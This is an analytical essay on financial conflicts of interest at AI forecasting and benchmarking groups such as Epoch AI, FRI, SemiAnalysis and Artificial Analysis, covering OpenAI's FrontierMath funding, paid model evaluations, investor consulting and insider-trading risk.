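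In its formal statement soon afterwards, Epoch AI said that the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it had needed permission only to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. In June 2025 Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that the group had been wrong to disclose the OpenAI funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

Besiroglu's account fits the formal statement if the contract kept OpenAI's name secret but let Epoch AI say that an AI company was paying. Sevilla's account also fits if he meant that staff had told people about an unnamed company. But if staff gave anyone OpenAI's name, either the contract allowed Epoch AI to name its client privately or the staff broke it. Outsiders would need to see the contract to know which. In any case, Epoch AI could have told every contributor that an AI company was funding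 the work.

The accounts of the holdout set also differ. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed and described it as a safeguard that let Epoch AI verify scores independently. Glazer said Epoch AI was still developing it, and the formal statement said the group was "finalizing" it. Besiroglu may have been thinking of problems that Epoch AI had set aside but not finished checking. But in January 2025 the holdout set couldn't yet help critics who were asking whether they could trust the o3 score.

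### The holdout set in use

Epoch AI gave exact figures for OpenAI's access later in 2025, when it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. FrontierMath had by then grown to 350 problems because OpenAI had also commissioned a harder group, Tier 4. The counts below come from Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

| Part of the benchmark | Problems | OpenAI has the problem | OpenAI has the solution |
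|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 300 | 247 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

Epoch AI therefore withheld 53 solutions in the original set, slightly more than it had promised. But OpenAI has the problems and could hire mathematicians to solve them. Tier 4 is better protected because Epoch AI withholds 20 problems as well as their solutions.

Even that protection is incomplete, because testing a model usually means sending the problems to its developer's servers. Epoch AI ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers for data security, but this is possible only when a developer lets other firms host its model.

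Epoch AI can look for signs of an unfair advantage by comparing how OpenAI's models do on problems whose solutions the company holds and on problems whose solutions it doesn't. A model that has benefited from OpenAI's access should do better on the first group. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problems | Solutions OpenAI holds | Solutions Epoch AI holds out |
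|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI found no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro, which would mean doing well on familiar problems but worse on new ones. It said that neither gap for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant.

These comparisons would detect only a large advantage. Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out solutions, so a model that solves about half the problems would need a gap of around 15 percentage points before chance became unlikely to explain it. If OpenAI's access had added five points to a score, Epoch AI probably couldn't have detected it.

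In Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI has never received. Those problems may be easier, which could hide a benefit from access to the others. Epoch AI could check this by comparing how models from Google or Anthropic, which have seen neither group, score on each.

### What Epoch AI promised

In its January 2025 statement, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public. In June, Sevilla said that Epoch AI would also keep ownership of the benchmarks it developed in future and give AI companies equal access to them.

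These promises came too late to change FrontierMath, since OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4 and remained the only AI company with access to the benchmark. Sevilla acknowledged that this had reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models.

Epoch AI's disclosure has improved since the contributing mathematicians wrote the problems without knowing about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Its results pages now carry a notice about both, and its announcement of GPT-5.4's record included the number of problems and solutions that OpenAI held.

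### OpenAI pays for corrections

Epoch AI's client list includes two more FrontierMath jobs for OpenAI in 2026, a "data audit" and a verifier for a new set of open problems.

Epoch AI also corrected the benchmark that year. A notice dated 11 May in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that staff believed most of the flags were right. After human review, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 (42% in total), leaving 338.

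The scale of the errors in FrontierMath was a surprise. When Epoch AI first released it, the group had estimated that 7% of the problems were wrong, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

The data audit that OpenAI paid for was probably all or part of this review, since both concerned errors in FrontierMath and took place in 2026. A line after the May notice states that OpenAI supports "this project", which could mean the whole benchmark. In its notes on the June version, Epoch AI acknowledges OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath but doesn't mention a paid audit.

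If they were the same work, OpenAI paid for a review that could change its scores and those of its rivals. An error in the answer key usually hurts the strongest models, because they are the most likely to find the right answer and have it marked wrong. Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, and only OpenAI models gained from the fixes. The corrections may have been fair, since those models were among the best at mathematics then.

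A review could still favour the client if staff looked for mistakes mainly in questions the client's models had been marked wrong on. Epoch AI seems to have avoided this by reviewing the whole benchmark and having people check the errors an AI flagged. It also kept the old results online, so readers can see which models score higher on the new version. It would help to know which company's AI was used, since a model may flag an error more readily when the official answer differs from its own.

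OpenAI owns most of the problems and had good reason to pay to fix them. Without the corrections, Epoch AI would have kept publishing scores based on a test with errors in 147 problems. A short note on who paid for the review, who did it and who approved the changes would have resolved most of the remaining doubts.

The verifier, presumably the program that checks solutions, raises fewer worries about leaked answers. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the open problems are ones that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, and Epoch AI includes only those whose solutions a computer can check. There is no answer key for a company to study, and a correct solution would be new mathematics however the model found it.

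A company with the verifier could, however, let its models make thousands of attempts and learn from those that pass. Epoch AI's client list doesn't show whether OpenAI gets the verifier before other companies. Under the promise of equal access, it shouldn't, especially since Schmidt Sciences, not OpenAI, paid for the pilot of the open-problems benchmark.

### Evaluations for Google and xAI

Google and xAI have both paid Epoch AI to evaluate their models. These jobs are simpler than FrontierMath because the client pays for an evaluation of its own model but doesn't own the test.

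xAI's model Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 in July 2025. Connection problems had stopped eight of the 48 attempts, and Epoch AI counted failures like these as wrong answers. xAI had paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits. Epoch AI said it had signed no NDA and would publish all results "regardless of performance", and in this case it published a very low score for a paying client.

xAI also commissioned a longer report, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*. The report had good news for the client. Grok 4 scored 88% on a combination of school competitions, against 85% for the previous best models. But its author also called some of the charts in xAI's launch announcement misleading. xAI had reported results on two competitions with a programming tool switched on, although their designers meant people to solve the problems by hand. It had also marked its own model's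 answers on a third competition without much transparency.

Google's report on Deep Think was also mixed. The model set FrontierMath records of 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4. But one mathematician Epoch AI hired to try it found that, in six of eight cases, it cited papers that didn't exist or didn't contain the results it claimed. The model also failed all ten attempts at each of two older International Mathematical Olympiad problems that Epoch AI gave it.

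Both reports suggest that Epoch AI's promise of editorial control has some substance. But they are weak evidence of how it would treat a client whose model did badly overall, since each had a record or near-record result to lead with. Both also advertise the same service to other developers, who may notice how Epoch AI treated the last client.

The clients still had some influence over what Epoch AI could test. xAI offered Grok 4 Heavy, a more powerful version of Grok 4, only through its website, where the model often searched for published solutions. xAI suggested that Epoch AI could approximate it by running Grok 4 several times and taking the best answer. xAI also supplied the details behind its own competition score, including the solutions it rated most highly. Epoch AI had little alternative and told readers about these limits.

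A company can also choose which model to have evaluated and when. Epoch AI limits the effect of this choice by testing many publicly available models for its own results pages, whether or not anyone commissions a report. If a company paid for reports only on its successes, readers could still find the scores of its other models.

Google and xAI also have reason to be uneasy, because they paid Epoch AI for tests that included FrontierMath, a benchmark owned by OpenAI, whose researchers had most of the answers. Google still had Epoch AI evaluate another system, its "AI co-mathematician", on FrontierMath in 2026.

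### Testing before release

In June 2025 Epoch AI was considering whether to test companies' models before release. Sevilla thought this would improve the group's skills and bring it closer to the developers, but he worried that NDAs would stop Epoch from sharing what it learned.

A short period of secrecy before a model's release would do little harm. Companies don't want to reveal unreleased models, and an evaluator that agrees to wait until launch can publish an independent score on the first day. Epoch AI had access to GPT-5.4 before its release and published the scores, but it didn't describe the terms of that access or say whether OpenAI paid for the evaluation.

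An NDA with no end date could be much worse. A company could have several groups test a model and publish only the favourable results, like the client in Metcalf's example of the training scheme. If it cancelled the model, nobody else would learn of any weakness the testers had found. A group could ask for the right to publish its results when the model is released or after six months, whichever comes first.

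### FRI's advice on scaling policies

Outsiders cannot assess FRI's confidential work for AI companies. Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, says the work has informed decisions about scaling policies, which are companies' own rules about which safeguards they must have in place before they develop or release more capable models. He says the work has mostly concerned the risks of biological and cyber attacks using AI, and which safeguards would reduce them.

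An AI company might ask a panel of experts to forecast how much a new model would raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack, with and without certain safeguards. If the answers were 1% with the safeguards and 3% without them, the company would have a reason to add them before release. But it could also quote only the 1% and call the model safe, although 1% might still be far too high.

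Outsiders can't check whether something like this has happened, because FRI hasn't published the questions it answered for the companies, the probabilities it gave them or the decisions that followed. Rosenberg believes the work has affected important decisions. A critic who thinks expert panels underestimate AI risk could as easily believe the work weakened the policies, and FRI can't answer that criticism without releasing the advice.

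The confidentiality may have little to do with payment. FRI reported no income from services in 2023 or 2024, so companies either paid it nothing in those years or gave money that it did not record as service income. Even an unpaid adviser can feel pressure to please a company, because the company may stop asking for advice. FRI plans to publish some of its private research on cyber risk, which would let readers judge at least part of this work.

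A company could make the advice easier to check by citing it in its scaling policy, along with the forecast that led to each rule. Readers could then compare each forecast with its rule and, some years later, with what happened.

### Turning down the money

A forecasting group can avoid some of these problems by refusing money from the companies it studies, but whether it can afford to do so depends on the kind of work it does.

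Testing publicly available models is fairly cheap, and donations could cover it. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI lets a model use up to a million tokens (small units of text) on each problem, so a run over all 326 private problems would use at most 326 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $3,300. A model priced ten times higher would cost about $33,000.

Building a benchmark is expensive because it takes many experts. Epoch AI had looked for other funders, so refusing OpenAI's money might have left it with a smaller benchmark or none. OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath therefore produced something of public value, but that does not excuse the secrecy, since Epoch AI could have taken the money and told contributors about it.

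Epoch AI has since found other ways to pay for benchmarks, including the gift from Schmidt Sciences and a 2025 commission from METR for a software engineering benchmark. Its latest grant from Coefficient Giving also lets it refuse an AI company's terms much more easily than it could in 2024.

A group that refuses fees may still depend on AI companies. It needs their permission to test unreleased models, and it may accept free computing credits, which help its budget as a fee would. A company that dislikes the results can withdraw both. Taking credits is easier to defend when every group that tests models can get them on the same terms.

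### If the law requires audits

Audit rules written in 2026, such as Illinois's SB 315, could turn occasional work for AI companies into a steady source of income. Companies now commission evaluations when they see some benefit in them. A law requiring a yearly outside check of their safety measures would make them buy one even when they expect embarrassing results.

If four developers each paid a group $300,000 a year for audit work, the group would earn $1.2 million, nearly a quarter of what Epoch AI spent in 2025. It could hire permanent staff and would not have to look for a new project every few months. Demand for the work would also depend less on donors' changing interests.

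Forecasting groups may win only part of this auditing work. An auditor must examine internal records and decide whether a company has followed its own rules, which is closer to accounting than to forecasting. A large audit firm might hire a group such as Epoch AI to test the models, or FRI to estimate how much a safeguard reduces risk. The smaller group would then depend on both the audit firm and the developer for access and payment.

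Groups may also have to choose between selling advice to a company and auditing it. If FRI had helped a company decide what its scaling policy should require, it would be a poor choice to judge whether the policy was adequate. The company will probably prefer an auditor that has been easy to work with.

A regulator could hire the auditors itself, much as the EU's AI Office pays FAR.AI's consortium to help it assess AI models. Developers could still cover the cost by paying the regulator a fee. This would stop them from choosing their own auditors, but a regulator may pay less and take months to award a contract.

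Audit laws could also give a forecasting group a financial interest in regulation. Epoch AI's policy work can include estimating how many developers a compute threshold would cover. If a law required companies above that threshold to buy audits, and Epoch AI sold audits, Epoch AI would be estimating the number of its own potential customers.

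## Private advice to investors and expert networks

An investor can be an easier client than an AI company because it can profit from bad news as well as good. A fund that learns a data centre is running late can sell the builder's shares, so it has no obvious reason to want an optimistic forecast. But it profits only if it learns of the delay before most other people do, which is awkward for a group that exists to inform the public.

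### What Epoch AI sells to investors

Epoch AI's smallest product is a private one-hour call with a senior analyst, which it schedules within four business days. Sample questions include what the announcement of a new cluster of AI chips means, and whether a company's claims about the computing power behind a model are true, which a fund might ask before buying part of an AI start-up.

Epoch AI's retainer can include "AI market forecasts". Clients with larger budgets can order monthly briefs, a custom study of the chip supply chain, or monitoring of data centres that aren't yet in the group's public database.

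Epoch AI's client list includes two investors. AIA Labs, the AI unit of the hedge fund firm Bridgewater Associates, bought consultations in 2025 and 2026. Sequoia Capital Global Equities, part of the venture capital firm Sequoia, commissioned research in 2025 on trends in the scaling of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. If developers are using much more computing power on that stage, they will need more chips and their models may improve faster, so an investor could use the research to value both chip makers and AI companies.

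Other investors may have paid for advice without appearing on the list, since Epoch AI says it may omit engagements under $30,000. It doesn't give a price for the one-hour call. If a call cost $1,000, a fund could buy 29 and stay below that threshold.

### Why speed and exclusivity are worth money

Suppose a Chinese developer announces that it trained a strong model with a tenth of the usual number of chips, and chip makers' shares fall 8% that day. A fund that owns those shares wants to know by the next morning whether the claim is plausible. If an analyst can show that the developer counted only its final training run and left out months of experiments, the fund can buy more shares while they are cheap. Four business days later, other investors will probably have worked this out, and the analysis may be worth nothing to the fund.

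Exclusivity is also valuable. If ten funds get the analyst's answer at once, they all buy, the price recovers within minutes, and each earns less.

Epoch AI's standard terms give clients a non-exclusive right to use its advice, so it can give another fund the same analysis. It doesn't appear to sell exclusivity, but in practice a private answer stays exclusive until somebody else asks the same question or Epoch AI publishes something on the subject.

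That is in tension with the group's purpose. In 2025 Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that by default most information about AI will belong to a few people who work closely with the technology, while everyone else gets a limited and delayed view. Epoch AI collects data to correct this. If it sold funds early access to new findings, it would add fund managers to the small group that learns about AI before everyone else.

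A call does no such harm if the analyst explains published work or applies it to the client's own investments, and the fee can pay for data that everyone uses. This line is harder to draw on a 24-hour retainer, because clients will often ask about events so recent that Epoch AI hasn't published anything on them. The analyst then has to work out something new for the client. Epoch AI could publish it a week later, but by then the client would have made its trades.

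### How expert networks work

Epoch AI's one-hour call resembles what an expert network sells. These firms sell investors calls with people who know an industry. They recruit engineers, doctors, managers and others as part-time consultants and match them to clients' questions. At one American network, consultants could earn hundreds of dollars an hour, and clients often paid tens of thousands of dollars a year, according to *Expert Networking Firm Sales Manager Sentenced in Manhattan Federal Court* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2011).

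Unlike Epoch AI's analysts, who are outsiders to the companies they discuss, an expert network's consultants may work for the companies whose shares the client is thinking of buying. This is why the calls can be so useful and why some have led to prosecutions.

The legal problem is material nonpublic information, meaning unpublished facts that would move a security's price. In the Los Angeles Times' *Insider trading case involving Primary Global Research widens* (2011), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that investors may legally buy expert advice through a network but may not trade on this kind of information. American courts generally also ask whether somebody broke a duty by revealing it. A fund can therefore pay an analyst to estimate a data centre's size from satellite photographs, even if nobody else has done so, but it can't trade on sales figures that a chip maker's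 employee has leaked.

Networks usually try to prevent leaks by making consultants promise not to discuss confidential matters or their current employer. Some clients also have their own compliance staff approve calls or listen in. These checks depend on the network's own staff, and some employees of Primary Global Research, a network in California, did not want them to work.

### The Primary Global Research case

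In February 2011 the SEC charged two employees of Primary Global and four of its consultants with passing secrets to hedge funds and other investors. Within a week it also charged a New York hedge fund and four portfolio managers and analysts. According to SEC (2012), trades based on information about companies such as Advanced Micro Devices, Seagate and Western Digital brought in more than $30 million. The tips came from technology company employees moonlighting as consultants. Courthouse News reported that consultants had received hundreds of thousands of dollars in "purported consulting fees".

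James Fleishman, a sales manager at the network, arranged calls between hedge funds and consultants he knew would reveal inside information. After a three-week trial, a Manhattan court found him guilty in September 2011, and Judge Jed Rakoff sentenced him to 30 months in prison that December. He also forfeited $49,150 and later agreed to be barred from working for investment advisers and brokers.

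Others involved received lighter sentences. One consultant got 18 months in prison, according to Law360's *Ex-Primary Global Tipster Gets 18 Months In Prison*. Two technology employees who had passed on tips and then cooperated got probation, according to Law360's *Primary Global Insider Trading Cooperators Dodge Prison*.

Fleishman's $49,150 was small compared with the $30 million, so a middleman can go to prison without making much money from the trades. That should worry anyone who arranges calls between investors and people with access to AI companies.

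A forecasting group's staff may know secrets too. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 before its release, and Google has paid it to evaluate models. One unpublished benchmark score would rarely matter much to a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent. It could matter more to Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 and has little to sell besides its models. An analyst who mentioned such a score on a call could put the group and its client in legal danger, even if the client had only asked a general question about AI progress.

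### Epoch AI's clause on inside information

Epoch AI's *Consultation General Terms and Conditions* deals mainly with leaks from clients to staff. Clients must not give Epoch AI unpublished information about themselves or their affiliates that a reasonable stockholder would consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell their securities, or that is likely to move the price beyond its normal daily swings.

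Epoch AI and its employees, contractors and consultants may rely on this promise when they make investment decisions. If someone investigates or sues them over their use of a client's inside information, the client has to cover their costs.

The promise is useful to an honest employee. Someone who owned shares in a chip maker and had just advised the company about chip demand would otherwise have to wonder whether selling them was legal. But the promise can't make a trade lawful for an employee who knows that the client has revealed inside information. The client might have to pay that employee's legal fees, but the employee could still go to prison.

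The clause also seems to leave a gap for investor clients. Read naturally, it covers facts about the client and its affiliates, but a fund's most sensitive knowledge may be about a company it has no formal tie to. For example, a fund manager might mention on a call that a cloud provider is about to cancel a large chip order. A court could read the clause more broadly, but an explicit ban on inside information about any company would remove the ambiguity.

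Clients have little protection against Epoch AI's staff telling them confidential information. The terms require each side to keep the other's secrets, so an AI company that has signed them can object if an analyst passes its results to a hedge fund. But the fund would have to stop trading the company's shares until the information became public, even if it had not asked for the results.

### Forecasters who own AI stocks

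The clause implies that some of Epoch AI's staff invest. The group itself holds semiconductor and AI stocks, so it gains when investors expect more spending on AI, and it publishes forecasts of that spending.

The financial temptation is probably small. If Epoch AI held $2 million of these stocks, a 5% rise would bring in $100,000, less than half of what it spends per employee in a year. Its reports are also unlikely to move the largest chip makers' share prices by close to 5%. But its data on a small data-centre company could have a much bigger effect, and an employee who bought shares in that company the day before publication might break the law and embarrass the group.

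Epoch AI could also lose several kinds of income at once. In July 2026 semiconductor stocks had their worst month since 2002, according to Mint's *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner?*. A longer slump would reduce the value of Epoch AI's portfolio while investors and AI companies were cutting their research budgets, and donors with money in AI might give less too. This financial exposure may make a forecaster slow to predict a slump.

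Epoch AI doesn't name the companies whose stocks it owns, and its funding page doesn't mention limits on trading by staff. If Epoch held only broad funds and published their approximate value once a year, that would remove most of the worry about individual companies.

### From an essay to a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has a far larger stake in his own forecasts. In June 2024 he published the essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness* argues that artificial general intelligence could arrive within years and would need vast numbers of chips and data centres. He then started a hedge fund with the same name to bet on these forecasts.

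Mint reports that he had raised $225 million for the fund by July 2024, while Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’*, relying on the New York Times, puts the initial sum at $100 million. Either way, the essay was a very effective advertisement. It could still have been sincere, since he later risked his reputation and other people's money on its main claim.

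The fund gained 193% in 2025 and another 439% in the first half of 2026, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on a German investment site. It had borrowed enough to hold about $4 of stocks for every $1 of its own capital. At that ratio, a 10% fall in the stocks costs 40% of the capital. When AI hardware stocks fell in July, the banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold most of its publicly traded shares to a rival, Citadel, at a discount.

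An investor who put $100 into the fund at the start of 2025 would have had about $1,580 by the end of June 2026 and about $550 three months later. Someone who invested at the end of June would have lost about two-thirds of their money in those three months. The fund's forecast of AI progress was much the same in both cases, so neither return is a good measure of the forecast. Aschenbrenner wrote afterwards that being too early is the same as being wrong.

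After starting the fund, he also gave Epoch AI the $200,000 shown on its donor list, which was for a benchmark pilot. On Manifund, the site that handled the grant, he said that better benchmarks would help people forecast advanced AI and inform policymakers. Under conflicts of interest, he wrote "No COIs".

The form covered relationships with the recipient but not whether he stood to gain from the research, so the answer may have been entirely correct. His fund gains no advantage from a benchmark that everyone sees at the same time, but it might from seeing the scores early. There is no public evidence that he asked for early access.

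Two other people connect the fund to Epoch AI. The German article names Carl Shulman, who gave Epoch AI $100,000 in 2023, as Aschenbrenner's partner in the fund. Mint lists Nat Friedman, who paid for the FrontierMath pilot, among the fund's backers. Shulman's gift came before the fund existed, and his and Aschenbrenner's gifts together make up about 0.6% of Epoch AI's listed donations, so they give the fund very little influence over the group. However, the donor list does not show that Shulman and Aschenbrenner are in the same hedge fund.

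### Leaving to found Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's co-founder and associate director, announced that he would lead a start-up called Mechanize. Three other Epoch employees left with him. Mechanize's goal was "full automation of all work", according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), and it planned to create the data AI systems would need to learn people's jobs.

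Besiroglu estimated the potential market by adding up wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and more than $60 trillion worldwide. Mechanize would begin with office work. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, praised the founders' work at Epoch AI but thought that automating most labour would be "a huge loss for most humans", according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*. Others questioned whether Besiroglu had a conflict of interest.

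Some critics argued that the departures would make it harder for forecasting groups to get information. People talk freely to a forecasting group because they expect it to use what they say to inform the public, and they may say less if its staff later use that knowledge to build a company. Defenders asked what information the founders had misused. They also argued that a group that hired only people worried about AI would produce biased forecasts.

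The defenders are right that nobody needs to share a funder's opinions to make good forecasts, and an employer can't make people forget what they have learned. A bigger concern is that, in the months before leaving, somebody thinking of starting a company can favour projects that would help it. Before the four left, Epoch AI had piloted benchmarks on software engineering and remote work, subjects close to Mechanize's business. These were also sensible subjects for a group that measures AI, and there is no public evidence that the founders chose them with a company in mind.

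Sevilla replied that Epoch AI was "not a company incubator" but it was natural for staff to leave for other things. He pointed out that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. If former staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch AI, the group may negotiate a fair price. That would compensate Epoch AI, but readers of an earlier report still wouldn't know that its author had been talking to investors at the time. Having to declare such talks to their director as soon as they begin would be a small burden on staff.

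### Which way investors push

Before it trades, a fund wants the forecast to be accurate and wants nobody else to have it. Once it has bought the shares, it wants other investors to see a favourable forecast, because their buying will push up the price. The same client could therefore ask a forecasting group to delay a report until it has traded, and then to publicise it. If groups noted on each public dataset whether a client had seen it first, and how many days earlier, readers could at least see how often investors had early access.

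A well-known forecaster can gain a lot when other investors hear an optimistic forecast. In a November 2026 letter to investors, Aschenbrenner argued that spare computing power would soon become far more valuable, a view that led him to bet on SharonAI, a small company that rents out computing power. Its shares rose by more than 50% after the letter circulated, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*.

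Aschenbrenner's fund held 8.07 million SharonAI shares, worth about $441 million, at the end of September (Singh, 2026, *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*). The price then fell 58% in October and another 11% by mid-November. If the fund still had all the shares and the price had changed little since, they were worth about $165 million before the letter spread, and the rise that followed added more than $80 million. Aschenbrenner may well have believed the forecast, but the fund could have made this money whether or not it was right.

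Investors who can't sell quickly have a simpler interest in good news about their holdings. Most of the money left in Aschenbrenner's fund is in private investments, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reported that his letter called Anthropic "shockingly cheap" and projected that its annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under tighter restrictions. He is also married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. These projections call for much the same caution as Anthropic's own would.

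A forecasting group should ask what an investor already owns. A hedge fund that can sell its shares tomorrow has good reason to pay for bad news. A venture capital firm that has to keep its stake in an AI company for years can use bad news in private, for example to avoid investing more, but it would rather the public didn't hear it, so its interests in public reports are close to those of the AI company.

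Investors may also draw a group towards subjects they can trade on. A fund with heavy debts cares more about next quarter's chip orders than about what AI will do in 2035, and no fund is likely to pay much for an estimate of how AI affects the risk of a pandemic. Too many investor clients would leave Epoch AI's staff little time for longer-term questions.

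## Subscriptions and data products sold to many buyers

A forecasting group can also sell one product to hundreds of buyers, as Good Judgment does with its FutureFirst subscription. If 400 customers each pay $5,000 a year and one threatens to cancel unless the group raises a forecast, refusing puts 0.25% of its sales at risk.

The data is expensive to produce, but selling another copy costs almost nothing. SemiAnalysis, which researches AI chips and data centres, builds its data-centre forecasts from permits, property records and satellite images of more than 6,000 sites. It was spending less than $100,000 a year on AI tools in November 2025 and about $11 million a year by July 2026, equal to more than a third of its payroll, according to *SemiAnalysis創辦人揭AI產業真相！*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, has also reported rising bills,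 because the newest models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* describes the expense as a problem for start-ups and academic labs with limited resources.

Customers can easily copy and share data products, so sellers have to restrict redistribution. Artificial Analysis sells each Pro subscription to a single person and asks anyone who wants to redistribute the data to get in touch. SemiAnalysis's *Legal Notice* requires permission to use even its free ratings of cloud providers to create an investment fund or index.

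Epoch AI lets anyone reuse its data if they credit the source, so a consultancy could download its figures on AI companies' revenue and sell them to a bank. Epoch AI can therefore charge only for what the public data doesn't include, such as its analysts' time.

### What SemiAnalysis sells

SemiAnalysis's newsletter has more than 250,000 subscribers. Most read it free, and a minority pay $500 a year for access to every article, according to Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026). The company expected more than $100 million in revenue in 2026, up from $20 million the year before, and had 85 staff in April.

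The newsletter probably brings in only a small part of that. If a tenth of the subscribers paid the full price, they would contribute $12.5 million. The rest comes from institutions, and SemiAnalysis' *Frequently asked questions* lists what they can buy:

- 14 industry models, mostly spreadsheets with forecasts of such things as chip shipments and electricity demand
- Core Research, a stream of weekly and occasional reports for investors
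- a monthly book of charts
- consulting, including retainers

One of the models, a breakdown of the parts and costs of an Nvidia server rack, has a public price of $10,000. Buyers have to ask the sales team for the prices of the others.

SemiAnalysis sells its models to customers including large cloud companies, smaller firms that rent out AI chips, chip makers, investors and government agencies. One model estimates how many AI chips each of more than 60 major chip buyers has bought. Cloud companies can therefore buy estimates of one another's purchases.

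### What Artificial Analysis sells

Artificial Analysis publishes many of its model scores for free and charges for more detailed data and reports. Its sales page, *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, lists a Pro subscription at $417 a month per person with yearly billing, or about $5,000 a year, and $499 a month with monthly billing. Pro subscribers can export data, build their own charts and read the industry reports.

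Artificial Analysis negotiates the price of its Enterprise version with larger organisations. This version adds workshops, strategy advice, custom tests of models and hardware, and forecasts of supply and demand for computing power. Artificial Analysis doesn't give its revenue or number of customers there. It names Google, Meta and Amazon among the organisations that have publicly cited its work, but citing it doesn't show that they paid for anything.

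Under its independence policy, Artificial Analysis doesn't let providers, the companies whose products it tests, pay for results, changes in method or a place on its website. This rules out selling places in the rankings, which would be the worst abuse, but a provider can still buy an Enterprise subscription or a custom test. A chip maker could use custom tests to find out why its hardware scores badly and fix the problem. That would be a legitimate service, but rivals that hadn't bought it might reasonably complain. Artificial Analysis could answer them by publishing a list of the ranked companies that are also customers.

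### Money from the companies they cover

Neither company publishes the share of its revenue that comes from firms it writes about or ranks. SemiAnalysis's share is probably large. Wallstreetcn reports that the companies SemiAnalysis covers are often paying clients, and quotes its founder, Dylan Patel, as boasting that "every major company in the world pays for our data and reports". Neither company lists advertising among its products, so the firms they cover could pay them mainly through consulting and data purchases.

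Some critics think SemiAnalysis uses harsh coverage to win consulting work. Jon Stevens, chief executive of the AI start-up Hot Aisle, made this accusation in late 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *殺翻光通訊後 SemiAnalysis惹議 業界揭其劣跡 許多公司慘遭魔手*, a Taiwanese news report. He says SemiAnalysis attacks a company's technology, the company buys advice under pressure, and SemiAnalysis then covers it more favorably. His main example is AMD, Nvidia's rival in AI chips. SemiAnalysis published a scathing article about AMD in December 2024, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, soon met Patel and publicly thanked him. Stevens says later reports treated AMD's weaknesses as problems it could solve.

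Stevens offers no proof that AMD paid, but he quotes an unnamed market observer who would be very surprised if it hadn't. The reviews may have become kinder because AMD fixed some of the faults SemiAnalysis had complained about. Outsiders could test the accusation by checking whether SemiAnalysis softened its tone as much towards companies that improved but never became clients. They would need a client list like Epoch AI's.

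Patel's investments create another conflict of interest. He owns shares in about 20 start-ups and has raised money for the cloud provider Fluidstack. SemiAnalysis gave Fluidstack a Gold in ClusterMAX, its public rating of companies that rent out AI chips, and Fluidstack has used the rating in its marketing. Patel has pointed out that Prime Intellect, another company he invested in, got only Bronze.

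Prime Intellect's Bronze rating is less reassuring about bias than it sounds, because Bronze is still a direct recommendation, although the lowest tier of one. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* covers 85 providers in the second edition of the ratings and recommends 37, including Prime Intellect. Fluidstack is among the top six. Patel might have invested in both companies because they were good, and two companies are far too few to show whether his investments affect the ratings.

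Wei Zhou, a former SemiAnalysis employee, has sued the company's founder, Patel, alleging that Patel told him to put internal information about Fluidstack into research reports and fired him when he refused. Patel says he fired Zhou for misconduct at work and has sued him in turn. No court ruling on either claim has been reported. Several clients phoned SemiAnalysis to ask how it handled their own information, and the company planned to commission an outside report to reassure them. Whoever wins the case, clients have good reason to ask, because they share secrets with a firm that sells research to their competitors.

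SemiAnalysis monitors staff accounts and restricts trading in hundreds of semiconductor and AI securities, according to its *Compliance Policies*. Another version, *Compliance Polices*, adds that staff need approval before every trade. A supervisory analyst with a financial industry qualification reviews research for institutional investors before release, but not the newsletter. Neither version explains how SemiAnalysis handles a report about a company that is also a client.

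### Readers, deadlines and sources

Subscribers as a group can reward a forecaster for reaching a particular conclusion, even if no single subscriber can demand it. People who pay for AI forecasts usually think AI is changing quickly, and many own shares whose value depends on it. A report that little has changed this quarter, even when accurate, gives them a weak reason to renew.

SemiAnalysis's readers seem to accept bad news about particular companies, since its revenue has grown while it has published plenty of such news. A forecast that the whole AI boom was ending would be a harder test. Many subscribers who believed it would have less use for a newsletter about AI chips, and some could no longer afford one if the forecast came true.

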